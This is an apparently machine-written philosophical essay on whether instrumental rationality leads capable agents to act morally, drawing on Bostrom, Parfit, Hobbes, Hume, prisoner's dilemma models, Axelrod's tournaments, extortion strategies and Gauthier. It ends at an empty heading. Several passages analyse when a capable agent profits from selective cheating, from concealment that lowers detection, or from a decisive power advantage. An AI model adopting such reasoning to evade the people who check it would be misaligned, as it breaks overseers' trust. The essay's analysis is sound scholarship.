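# Does instrumental rationality lead highly capable agents to act morally?

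## The question and the ideas it depends on

Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means that serve the goals one already has, whatever those goals are. Philosophers since Plato have asked whether enough of this skill would lead an agent to act morally, and in the twentieth century game theorists began studying the question with mathematical models of choice. Those who hope the answer is yes have suggested that cooperation might serve an agent's own goals, that agents others can trust might get better deals, or that acting for reasons at all might already commit an agent to morality. The philosopher Gregory Kavka gave the name "reconciliation project" to the attempt to show that acting morally is compatible with rational prudence. Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, ranks it among the oldest and hardest problems in philosophy, and reports that Kavka believed most philosophers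 of his time expected it to fail.

Suppose an agent that wants only apples comes to someone else's orchard and knows that nobody will ever find out if it takes the fruit. The question about conduct is whether the agent will leave the apples alone. The question about motivation is whether understanding that stealing is wrong would give it any motive to leave them. The question about existence is whether it is true that the agent ought to leave them, given that doing so would serve nothing it wants.

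Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The agent might stay out of the orchard because of a dog, and so act rightly without any moral motive. It might also steal while knowing that stealing is wrong, and the theft would still be wrong. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on the goals of advanced artificial agents, separates the question of conduct from the others for a practical reason. He grants that it can matter a great deal whether a system's behaviour is morally justifiable, but a system that fails every such test may still be powerful enough to change the world. Someone who wants to predict what it will do should therefore look at how well it pursues its goals.

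### Goals, means and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) illustrates the distinction with a man who wants to visit a library only because he hopes to meet a librarian there. If someone introduces them elsewhere, the man has no unfulfilled desire left, although he never saw the library. What Parfit calls the Instrumental Theory holds that a person has most reason to do whatever would best achieve what he now wants for its own sake, and that nobody can fault those desires themselves.

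Decision theorists make instrumental rationality precise with expected utility. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how well the outcome satisfies the agent's final goals. For each option, it multiplies the utility of every outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results. Then it takes the option with the highest total.

Suppose the apple agent's utility is the number of apples it gets. It can buy 4 apples for certain, or try to steal 10 with a one-in-ten chance of being caught and ending up with nothing. Stealing has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, compared with 4 for buying, so it steals. If the chance of being caught were above 60 per cent, stealing would be worth less than 4 and the agent would buy. The wrongness of theft doesn't enter the calculation. Now suppose an equally skilled agent also counts each apple the owner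 loses as heavily as an apple it gains, and that a sale leaves the owner no worse off. For this agent, a successful theft is worth 10 − 10 = 0, so it buys even if it has no chance of being caught.

Utility in this sense differs from self-interest. Chappell (2021) stresses in *Parfit's Ethics* that people can care about more than their own interests, and can also fail to care about those interests at all. Someone who knowingly chooses a painful death to save several strangers may be doing what he most wants. If so, he has made no mistake by the instrumental standard, although he is irrational according to Rational Egoism, the theory that each person has most reason to make his own life go as well as possible.

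### The man who does not mind future Tuesdays

Many philosophers think that rationality involves more than this. Parfit compared the instrumental theory with two richer ones. On the Deliberative Theory, what counts is what a person would want if he knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences, rather than what he wants now. On the Critical Theory, which Parfit favoured, some desires are irrational in themselves, and reason may require others.

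Parfit's best-known case for the Critical Theory is an imaginary hedonist who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures that will fall on a future Tuesday. During each Tuesday he minds pain as much as anyone does, yet beforehand he will choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is merely a name on a conventional calendar, so his preference doesn't rest on a factual mistake. Parfit concludes, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

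The case is harder to imagine than it looks. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to the philosopher Sharon Street, discusses her point that if the man's preferences flip at midnight, his earlier and later selves in effect work against each other, with the earlier ones planning to make sure that the Tuesday self suffers. Each self could still be an excellent planner despite this conflict.

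Making the man's desires consistent would not help either. Chappell observes that the man could remove the arbitrary exception by becoming indifferent to all future agony, which would only make his error more thorough. So if the man is making a mistake, it lies in what he cares about, and checking his desires against one another will not be enough to correct it.

Bostrom doesn't say whether the man is irrational. He asks readers to grant only that the man is "not necessarily unintelligent", where intelligence means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The man could be flawless at all of these and still lack some sensitivity to what Bostrom calls "objective reason". The example is therefore compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any degree of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom's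 definition of intelligence is narrow, but it is the right one for a question about conduct, because the man will book the Tuesday operation whether or not philosophers decide to call him irrational.

Even the richer standard may not require people to act morally. Parfit imagines a man who cares greatly about everyone within a mile of his home and very little about anyone beyond it, and calls this pattern irrational because the line is arbitrary. But he writes that having no concern for others at all, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". Parfit says a defender of the Critical Theory could go further and claim that reason requires each of us to care about morality and other people's needs, but he deliberately leaves open whether this is true.

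### Moral facts, conduct and motives

An objective moral fact is a truth about right or wrong that does not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. If it is an objective moral fact that stealing the apples is wrong, then it is wrong even if the whole village approves of it, and even if honesty would serve none of the thief's desires.

Parfit held a similar view about reasons. As Chappell explains it, Parfit thought that some things matter objectively, so everyone has reason to care about them whatever desires they start with, and a person who fails to care makes a mistake, much like a person who ignores evidence. But a claim about what an agent has reason to do is not obviously the same as a claim about what is right. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, thought that "What is rational?" and "What is right?" were in the end one question, since both concern what we have most reason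 to do. A century later, Parfit saw the two questions as more distinct, and wrote that we now doubt whether reason requires us to act morally. If they are distinct, someone could hold that the apple agent acts wrongly and yet has no reason to stop.

Moral conduct, by contrast, is outwardly doing what morality requires, whatever the motive. Thomas Hobbes distinguished just actions from just men in "Of Other Lawes of Nature", the fifteenth chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651). An unrighteous man who behaves well out of fear remains unrighteous, he argued, because the "apparant benefit" of the act shapes his will, not its justice. Arguments that honesty benefits the agent can at most establish moral conduct. Other people may need nothing more, but they can rely on conduct motivated by fear or profit only while that motive lasts.

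### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model of cases in which each person's best choice leads to a bad result for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

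In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two growers who want only apples promise not to raid each other's trees. Each can cooperate by keeping the promise or defect by breaking it. They meet only once, and each must choose without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the grower whose choice labels the row.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
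|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other grower cooperates, defecting brings 5 and cooperating brings 3. If the other defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Defecting is better either way, so defection strictly dominates cooperation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. The other grower faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

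A grower who is unsure whether the neighbour will cooperate still does better, on average, by defecting. If the neighbour cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q on average and defecting is worth 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + q, which is positive for every value of q and increases as the neighbour becomes more likely to cooperate.

This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that q stays the same whatever the grower decides. This assumption fails in arguments that reputation or a visibly honest character can make honesty advantageous, because there the neighbour's behaviour depends partly on what kind of agent he is dealing with. The second assumption is that the payoffs already include everything the grower cares about. Suppose she valued the neighbour's apples as much as her own, and so added the two payoffs in each cell. Cooperating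 would then be worth 6 to her if the neighbour cooperated and 5 if he defected, while defecting would be worth 5 or 2. Cooperation would become her dominant choice because her values had changed, without her being any cleverer.

Cooperation in a game is also not necessarily moral. In Tucker's story, the suspects cooperate by keeping silent to the police, and two firms that fix prices cooperate at their customers' expense. The game is relevant to morality when cooperating means keeping a promise or sparing someone harm, as in the orchard example.

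### What "strategic dominance" can mean

Someone who claims that moral behaviour is, or is not, "strategically dominant" may have any of three things in mind.

In game theory, a dominant strategy is a choice that does better than every alternative, whatever the other players do. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, defection is the dominant strategy, however intelligent the players are.

"Dominance" can also mean that one way of behaving outperforms its rivals in competition, as a firm may dominate a market. Dominance in this sense depends on who meets whom. If cooperators and defectors each meet their own kind nine times in ten, then with the payoffs above, cooperators average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points a meeting, while defectors average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Cooperators score higher on average, although each of them would have scored more in every meeting by defecting.

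Finally, an agent may dominate others through a decisive power advantage, which lets it get its way whether or not they agree. A grower who can strip his neighbour's trees without fear of retaliation is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because the neighbour has no move that could hurt him. This matters for the hope that capable agents will be good, because great capability can give an agent such an advantage, and a proof that cooperators prosper among equals does not apply to an agent in that position.

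### Gyges, the Foole and the knave

Philosophers worried about these cases long before game theory existed. In *Three against Justice*, Gauthier (1982) compares the three most famous challengers to justice: Plato's shepherd, Hobbes's fool and Hume's knave.

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon argues that people value justice as a compromise between the best outcome, wronging others without being punished, and the worst, being wronged without being able to take revenge. Most people lack the power to secure the best outcome, so they agree on laws. He tells of a Lydian shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible at will, kills the king and takes the kingdom. Glaucon concludes that anyone with such a ring would have no reason to be just. Vanderschraaf points out that the ring made the shepherd invisible but not invulnerable, and that a blind assassin with sharp hearing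 might still have killed him. In Vanderschraaf's version, a shrewder shepherd would have left the throne alone and preyed on the Lydians unseen, keeping his good name because they never knew whom to punish.

Plato adds a test that removes reputation from the calculation. Glaucon and his brother Adeimantus ask Socrates to show that people have good reason to be just even if everyone will believe them unjust, and even if they could do wrong and still be believed just. Socrates answers that injustice corrupts the soul of the person who commits it. This would motivate the apple agent only if the state of its soul affected its supply of apples. Plato could reply that a corrupt soul is bad for its owner whether or not the owner minds. That may be true, but it is a claim about what is good for the agent, not about what serves its goals.

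Hobbes's Foole says that there is no such thing as justice. Springborg (2010) notes in *Hobbes’s Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* that his name comes from the psalm in which the fool says in his heart that there is no God. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them may be called injustice. He doubts only that breaking them is always against reason. His case is sharpest when his partner has already performed, since he then has the benefit and would have to give something up to perform in return. He presses the point hardest where the prize is so great that its winner can ignore "the power of other men", as when someone gains a kingdom by treachery. Such a case involves a decisive power advantage, which Glaucon's discussion of reputation does not address.

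Hobbes replies that we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee, not by a lucky result, as expected utility theory also does. In a state of war nobody can survive without allies. A man who breaks his word thereby declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. He can then join or stay in an alliance only through his allies' mistakes, which he cannot reasonably count on. *Of Other Lawes of Nature* gives two answers to the case of winning a crown by rebellion. The rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to do the same to him. These arguments depend on circumstances. They hold for someone who needs allies and whose allies are likely to find him out, but in the Foole's hardest case he no longer needs allies.

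David Hume's *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) describes a "sensible knave" who can profit from dishonesty without a magic ring or a throne. The knave agrees that society could not survive without respect for property and that honesty is a good policy in general. But he also sees that an occasional dishonest act would add a good deal to his fortune without considerably damaging the social order. So he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". Hume adds the idea that an agent can be selectively dishonest. Because the knave behaves well almost everywhere, he is very hard to tell from an honest man. Showing him that honesty is usually in his interest adds nothing to what he already believes.

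Hume admits that it will be "a little difficult" to find an answer that would satisfy a man who thinks this way. Instead, he describes most people, who feel too strong a dislike of treachery for profit to outweigh it. They value peace of mind and a clear view of their own conduct, and Hume thinks a knave who gives these up has traded them for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Annette Baier, in *Artificial Virtues and the Equally Sensible Non-Knaves*, defends this line against Gauthier. She argues that the honest man's psychology differs from the knave's, so it is prudent for him to go on abhorring secret dishonesty. She is surely right about the honest man. But on her defence, whether honesty is prudent depends on what an agent already cares about, and an agent that wants only apples has no dislike of treachery.

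One of Hume's remarks does apply to such an agent. He observes that knaves who mean to cheat only in moderation tend to meet a temptation they can't resist and lose everyone's trust for good, because "nature is frail". A more capable knave would be less frail and better at judging when cheating is safe.

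## When cooperation pays: repeated dealings and reputation

How safe it is to cheat depends on what the other side can do afterwards. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the neighbour can do nothing, because the game is over. But people who exchange promises usually deal with each other again, and game theorists model this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this version, the same two growers face the same choice every season, for the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 or 0, and remember earlier seasons.

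A grower usually values a harvest next season less than the same harvest today, if only because the neighbour may have moved away by then. The discount factor, δ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a payoff for each season of delay. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 next season is worth 2.7 now, and a payoff of 3 in this and every later season is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

Suppose the neighbour is a permanent retaliator, who keeps his promise until someone raids him and then raids that person every season for ever. A grower who always keeps her promise to him gets 3/(1 − δ). If she raids him, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later season, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays if

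3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A grower who wants only apples will therefore leave the neighbour's trees alone if she cares about next season at least half as much as this one.

The result depends on the growers having no known last season. If both know that the tenth season will be their last, neither has anything to lose by raiding in it. Both will therefore raid in the tenth season whatever happens in the ninth, so they have no reason to hold back in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier season, back to the first.

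### Cheating that may go unnoticed

So far we have assumed that the neighbour notices every raid, but in a real orchard he might blame birds for the missing fruit. Let d be the probability that he notices a raid, and suppose that an unnoticed raid doesn't affect what he does later.

Raiding gets the grower 5 this season instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the neighbour notices, which happens with probability d, the grower gets 1 instead of 3 in every later season. At a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18. Her expected loss is therefore 18d, and she does at least as well by staying honest only if 18d is at least 2, so d must be at least 1/9, or about 0.11. Planning to raid every season until the neighbour notices doesn't change this threshold, because the grower faces the same gamble each time.

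For other discount factors, the lowest detection probability at which honesty pays is (1 − δ)/δ:

| Discount factor | Lowest d at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

Greater capability can favour either cooperation or cheating, depending on the skill. Foresight favours cooperation. A grower whose discount factor would be 0.9 if she thought about later harvests, but who never looks beyond the present season, behaves as if it were zero. Teaching her to plan would make her more honest. (Planning won't help if she doesn't care about next year, since that is a matter of her goals, not her skill.) Skill at concealment favours cheating because it lowers d, the chance of being caught. Gyges's ring of invisibility sets d to zero, and then no amount of patience makes honesty more profitable than cheating.

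A capable agent can also choose when to cheat, as Hume's knave does. Suppose the neighbour is certain to notice a raid in nine seasons out of ten, but in the tenth he is away at market and would notice only one raid in twenty. A grower who cannot tell these seasons apart faces an average detection probability of about 0.9 and stays honest. A grower who can tell them apart waits for the market trip, when she can gain 2 at an expected loss of about 1. The neighbour may also become more capable and hire a watchman. The outcome depends on how good one side is at hiding compared with how good the other is at noticing, and we can't tell which of these will grow faster just from knowing that everyone has become more capable.

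### Reputation

Even if two partners never meet again, others who hear that one of them cheated can punish the cheat. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, distinguishes direct reciprocity, which works through repeated meetings between the same individuals, from indirect reciprocity, which works through reputation.

In a simple model of reputation, each grower meets a different neighbour every season. Everyone cooperates with growers in good standing and raids those who have lost it. A grower who cheats loses her standing if other growers hear about it, which happens with probability d. She gains 2 now and risks losing 2 a season from then on, so, as before, honesty is the better choice at a discount factor of 0.9 if d is at least 0.11. But d now depends on how well news spreads through the village, because a cheat keeps her standing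 if her victim notices but nobody else hears about it.

This model has a difficulty that the two-person game lacks, because the people who punish the cheat are not the people she robbed. Someone who meets a known cheat expects her to raid, so he gets 1 by raiding her and 0 by keeping faith. But if the villagers hold every raid against the raider, even a raid on a cheat, he risks his own standing, worth 18, to gain that 1. Unless gossip is very poor, he will let her rob him, and so will everybody else. To keep the threat of punishment credible, the villagers have to excuse raids on cheats, which requires knowing the victim's past as well as the raider's.

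In this model, the villagers could instead withdraw good standing from anyone who trades with outsiders, or who refuses to help rob an unpopular family. The threat of losing 2 a season would enforce those rules as well as it enforces honesty.

### No strategy is best against everyone

Defection is the dominant strategy in a single prisoner's dilemma, but no strategy is dominant when the game is repeated. The table shows the total payoff of three strategies against three kinds of opponent, at a discount factor of 0.9.

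| | Against an unconditional defector | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a permanent retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 50 | 14 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Retaliate permanently | 9 | 30 | 30 |

Against an unconditional defector or an unconditional cooperator, the best reply is to defect every time, since nothing one does will change how either behaves. The best reply to a permanent retaliator is to cooperate every time.

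A player can't get the best result in all three columns by first finding out whom she is facing, because an unconditional cooperator and a permanent retaliator behave identically as long as she cooperates. The only way to tell them apart is to defect, which permanently ends the retaliator's cooperation. If she never defects, she gets 30 from the unconditional cooperator when she could have had 50. So no strategy does best against both, and none is dominant. *Active Player Modeling in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the more general point that every strategy is stronger against some opponents and weaker against others.

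### The folk theorem

A rational player's best strategy therefore depends on what she expects others to do. Game theorists look for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. Two unconditional defectors are in equilibrium, and so are two permanent retaliators if they are patient enough.

According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the payoff for mutual defection, which is 1 in the orchard game.

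Some of these outcomes are very unfair. Suppose one grower, Ada, raids her neighbour Ben every second season, while Ben never raids her. Ada averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4 and Ben averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Both understand that if either departs from this pattern, they will raid each other for ever. At a discount factor of 0.9, Ben does better by submitting, even in a season when he knows Ada will raid him. Submitting gives him 0 now, 3 next season, 0 after that and so on, which is worth about 14.2. Fighting back gives him 1 in every season, which is worth 10. Ada has even less reason to change. Both are instrumentally rational, even though Ada robs Ben every second season.

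*Coalition Dynamics as Morality*, an online essay, concludes from equilibria like this one that game theory probably contains no objectively correct morality, because the best policy depends too much on which players one meets. This seems right about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The folk theorem shows that rational agents can cooperate fairly, but it gives them no reason to prefer fair cooperation to the arrangement between Ada and Ben.

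### Axelrod's tournaments

Since theory allows so many outcomes, the political scientist Robert Axelrod turned to computer tournaments around 1980. He invited people to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recount the tournaments and rerun the second using the surviving code.

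The first tournament had 14 entries. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and the highest average score won. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Tit-for-tat also won the second tournament, for which Axelrod received 63 strategies, many from people who knew the result of the first. He no longer told players how long a match would last.

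A tit-for-tat player can never outscore her opponent within a match. She defects only after he has defected, so she finishes level with him or slightly behind. She wins tournaments because she and her opponents tend to do well together, while more aggressive players lower each other's scores. Axelrod credited the strategy's success to five properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, it does not try to beat its opponent, and it is simple enough for others to understand. *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that an opponent who recognises tit-for-tat can see that his best course is to cooperate always. This holds only if he is patient enough. If he defects once and then returns to cooperating, he gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so he does at least as well by cooperating throughout if 3δ is at least 2, where δ is his discount factor. Because tit-for-tat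 forgives, it deters defection less effectively than permanent retaliation, requiring a discount factor of about 0.67 rather than 0.5.

Tit-for-tat was not certain to win the second tournament. When Knight and colleagues reran the tournament 25,000 times, tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate variant that could escape cycles of retaliation, won about 31 per cent and might easily have become the famous strategy instead. The other entries also suited tit-for-tat unusually well. Many entrants had designed their programs to resemble it or cooperate with it, and players cooperated in three-quarters of moves on average.

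When the researchers added 209 strategies that other people had developed since, Borufsen's program was the best of the originals, in sixteenth place. Most of the programs above it had been trained automatically, by an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a strategy to raise its score. These programs cooperated with one another but seem to have owed part of their success to exploiting weaker ones. The advice that best fits their behaviour includes being "a little envious" and not being afraid to be clever, which contradicts two of Axelrod's five properties. This result is more informative than the original victory about whether skill leads to good conduct, because it shows that optimisation produced programs that defect selectively, against opponents they can exploit.

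### Mistakes and forgiveness

Real agents make mistakes, and tit-for-tat handles them badly. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, just as the first returns to cooperation. The first then retaliates for that defection, and they continue to take turns defecting. Each now averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If the match is long enough, they spend equal time in all four outcomes and average only (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25, however rare the mistakes are.

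When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1 per cent chance of each move coming out wrong, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and tit-for-tat dropped below tenth place. The new winner cooperated slightly less than the average player. They note that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have prepared for mistakes if the rules had mentioned them.

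One remedy is generous tit-for-tat, in which a player always cooperates after her opponent cooperates and sometimes cooperates after he defects. If she forgives one defection in three, two such players recover from a mistake after about three rounds on average. One in three is roughly the most she can forgive without making it profitable for him to defect from time to time. He gains 2 by defecting once. If he then returns to cooperation, he loses 3 in the next round unless she forgives him, so his expected loss is 3 × 2/3 = 2, the same as his gain.

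Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift. A player who follows this rule repeats her last move if it brought her 3 or 5 and changes it if it brought her 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. But if her opponent always cooperates, an accidental defection brings her 5, so she keeps defecting until another accident stops her. The same rule that restores cooperation between two such players also leads her to exploit a harmless partner.

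### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some simple strategies can force an opponent to accept an unfair share, which many researchers had for decades assumed was impossible. These belong to a class they call zero-determinant strategies, with which one player can enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does.

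In their worked example, the extorter makes sure that her gain above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, is always three times her partner's. She needs to remember only the previous round:

| What happened in the last round | Probability that she cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| She cooperated, he defected | 1/2 |
| She defected, he cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

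If the partner gives in and cooperates every time, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. Her average score is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and his is (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11, or about 1.91. Her gain above 1 is 2.73 and his is 0.91, the three-to-one ratio she set out to enforce. If he refuses and always defects, they both end up defecting permanently and he gets 1. As long as she won't change her strategy, he does best by always cooperating.

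This case is uncomfortable because the partner's skill at pursuing his own goal works against him. Press and Dyson describe a partner who keeps adjusting his play to raise his own score but never considers that she might be adjusting hers. The better he optimises, the more surely he ends up cooperating fully and raising her score. A partner who thinks about her as an agent can instead refuse, which lowers both their scores, in the hope that she will settle for less. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusal fails if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it. If both players know about these strategies, they can also agree that each will hold the other's score at the cooperative level of 3.

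### When extortion fails and generosity spreads

An extorter does badly against anyone who won't give in. If two extorters meet, each tries to gain three times as much as the other. Both can succeed only if neither gains anything, so they end up with 1 each. The same happens when an extorter meets a tit-for-tat player, who always finishes about level with her opponent. In a population where successful strategies spread, extortion therefore becomes less successful as it becomes more common.

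Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, found that extortion strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that "generous" strategies tend to replace them. Under these strategies, which are also zero-determinant, either both players get the full reward for mutual cooperation or the generous player falls further short of it than the opponent does. A generous player loses to a defector head to head but does very well with other generous players. In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, populations that began with extortion moved to generosity. When the simulations allowed every strategy that remembers one round, populations spent more than a hundred times as long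 near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

Very small populations are an exception, because with only two or three competitors, lowering a rival's payoff helps almost as much as raising one's own. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) reports that extortion also has better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, since an extorter then never has to face another extorter. It gives the example of a host species that enslaves the organisms living inside it. Adami and Hintze found that extortion can also be stable if extorters have an informational advantage that lets them recognise each other, because they can then treat each other well and exploit everyone else. This last exception is especially relevant to highly capable agents, since recognising other extorters takes skill.

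Even where generosity spreads, it may not last. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) found a cycle in which extorters help a large population move from selfish strategies to compliant ones, which other strategies can then subvert. Nowak's simulations are more encouraging. In populations of 100 where individuals rarely tried new strategies, many prisoner's dilemmas stayed at low payoffs. In populations of 1,000 where individuals tried a random strategy about once in a hundred updates, every prisoner's dilemma he studied reached the highest possible payoff. Cooperation usually breaks down because reciprocators gradually become too lenient, which lets defectors back in. He argues that a large and varied population slows this drift.

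Experiments with people have produced conflicting results. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) found that extorters earned less than generous players, but *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) found that extorters earned more over long games.

These evolutionary results describe which strategies spread through a population, so they do not show that an individual does best by being generous. An agent who meets a single partner, and knows he will adapt to whatever she does, gets 3.73 a round by extorting him and 3 by being fair, even though extortion would die out in a large population.

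### Is virtue a dominating strategy?

This research has led many people to hope that virtue "isn't its own reward, it's a dominating strategy", as the online notebook *Ethics, Game Theory and Biology* (2001, updated 2026) puts it. The writer immediately puts this more cautiously, asking how far one can show that ethical behaviour is a very good bet for someone who wants to come out ahead materially, and admits that nice people sometimes lose.

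Taken literally, the claim is false, since the repeated game has no dominant strategy. The nearest thing to one may be the "friendly rival" strategies that *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* identifies by searching through rules that remember three rounds. A player who uses one cooperates fully with others who use it and never lets an opponent earn a higher payoff than she does. The paper argues that these strategies resist replacement in populations of any size. But a strategy can resist replacement without being the best reply to every opponent, which dominance requires. Against an unconditional cooperator, for example, a player still gets the most by defecting every time.

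There is better support for the more cautious claim that patient agents who meet often and notice what others do have good reason to reciprocate. The strength of that reason depends on the strategies of the agents they meet. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that performs well across diverse settings.

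Reciprocity also differs from virtue. An ancient observation is that even a band of robbers must keep certain principles among themselves, but their victims gain nothing from this. A reciprocator keeps her commitments to people who can reward or punish her. Someone who cannot or will never retaliate gives her no such incentive, and we would most want a virtuous agent to differ from a clever one when dealing with such people.

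### Tournaments between moral rules

*Morality* (Studtmann, Gouri Suresh and Wiedenbeck, 2024), a preliminary draft whose results may change, tests moral theories against each other by comparing 31 rules for evaluating outcomes in two-player games. Five are base rules. A selfish agent considers only its own payoff, a utilitarian agent considers the average of both players' payoffs, and a Kantian agent judges each action by what would happen if both players chose it. The other two base rules are to care only about the other player and to care only about whoever does worse. The remaining 26 rules combine these, letting an agent choose among several standards. The paper pairs every rule with every rule, including itself, in games played only once with random payoffs.

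In direct contests, selfishness beat every other rule. But two selfish agents together achieved only about 60 per cent of the best possible payoff, compared with about 94 per cent for two agents who combined the utilitarian and Kantian rules. This allowed other rules to compete in mixed populations. Eight of them did better against selfish agents than selfish agents did against each other, and all eight included the Kantian rule. Agents following the Kantian rule alone could make up a quarter of the population in equilibrium. The most successful combination, the Kantian rule with selfishness, reached 60 per cent. Agents following it cooperate on some occasions and defect on others, so it is less moral than the Kantian rule alone.

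The random payoffs probably account for much of this, since only about one in twelve such games is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a Kantian agent who meets a selfish one cooperates and gets 0, while a selfish agent in her place would get 1. The Kantian rule must therefore have gained its share of the population in other kinds of game, where matching the other player's choice or avoiding a clash is more useful.

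*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a richer simulation, in which language models play agents with different moral outlooks who must survive and share resources. Selfish agents did badly in every setting, and when resources were scarce they sometimes killed one another pre-emptively. Judging other agents' characters also took considerable effort, which a table of payoffs cannot capture. The result is suggestive, but the agents' behavior may have been shaped by the models' training on human writing, in which selfish characters often come to a bad end.

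Work on machine learning also shows the weakness of a purely Kantian rule. *Kant-Q* (2026) presents a method for training an artificial agent to choose the action that every agent would want all agents to take. In the orchard game, it would keep the promise, because 3 is better than 1. The method suits copies of one system that share a resource, because each copy reasons as the others do. Agents from different developers may not, and one that looked only for its best reply would raid the Kantian agent every season. *Kant-Q* therefore proposes testing whether the other agents are Kantian and, if they are not, choosing the best reply to what they do. An agent with that safeguard would cooperate only with agents that passed the test, so the others would benefit from being able to pass it.

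## Whether it pays to become a trustworthy agent

If some agents cooperate only with partners whose character they have checked, others have a motive to develop a character that passes the check. David Gauthier built a moral theory on this idea. He meant it to work even when two strangers meet only once and nobody else will learn what they did, so neither fear of retaliation nor concern for reputation gives them a reason to be honest.

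Gauthier had once thought this was impossible. In 1967 he wrote that a person who needs a non-moral reason for being moral "cannot have it". By his 1983 lecture *The Incompleat Egoist*, he had changed his mind, but he was careful about what he would have to prove. Suppose ten people can each buy one unit of a public good, such as street lighting. A unit costs its buyer $5 and is worth $1 to each of the ten. If everyone buys one, each person gets $10 worth of light for $5. But a buyer gets back only $1 of her own $5, so each person saves $4 by not buying, and no one buys a unit.

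Gauthier argues that egoism does not defeat itself just because the ten do badly as a group. None of them has made a mistake, because each has given the best reply to what the others do. Each does badly because of what the other nine choose. To persuade an egoist, Gauthier has to show that her own egoism makes her worse off.

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) works out what agreement rational agents would make, then asks whether it would be rational to keep it. He argues that an agent who is disposed to break agreements whenever she would gain from it loses partners who would otherwise cooperate with her.

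### The bargain

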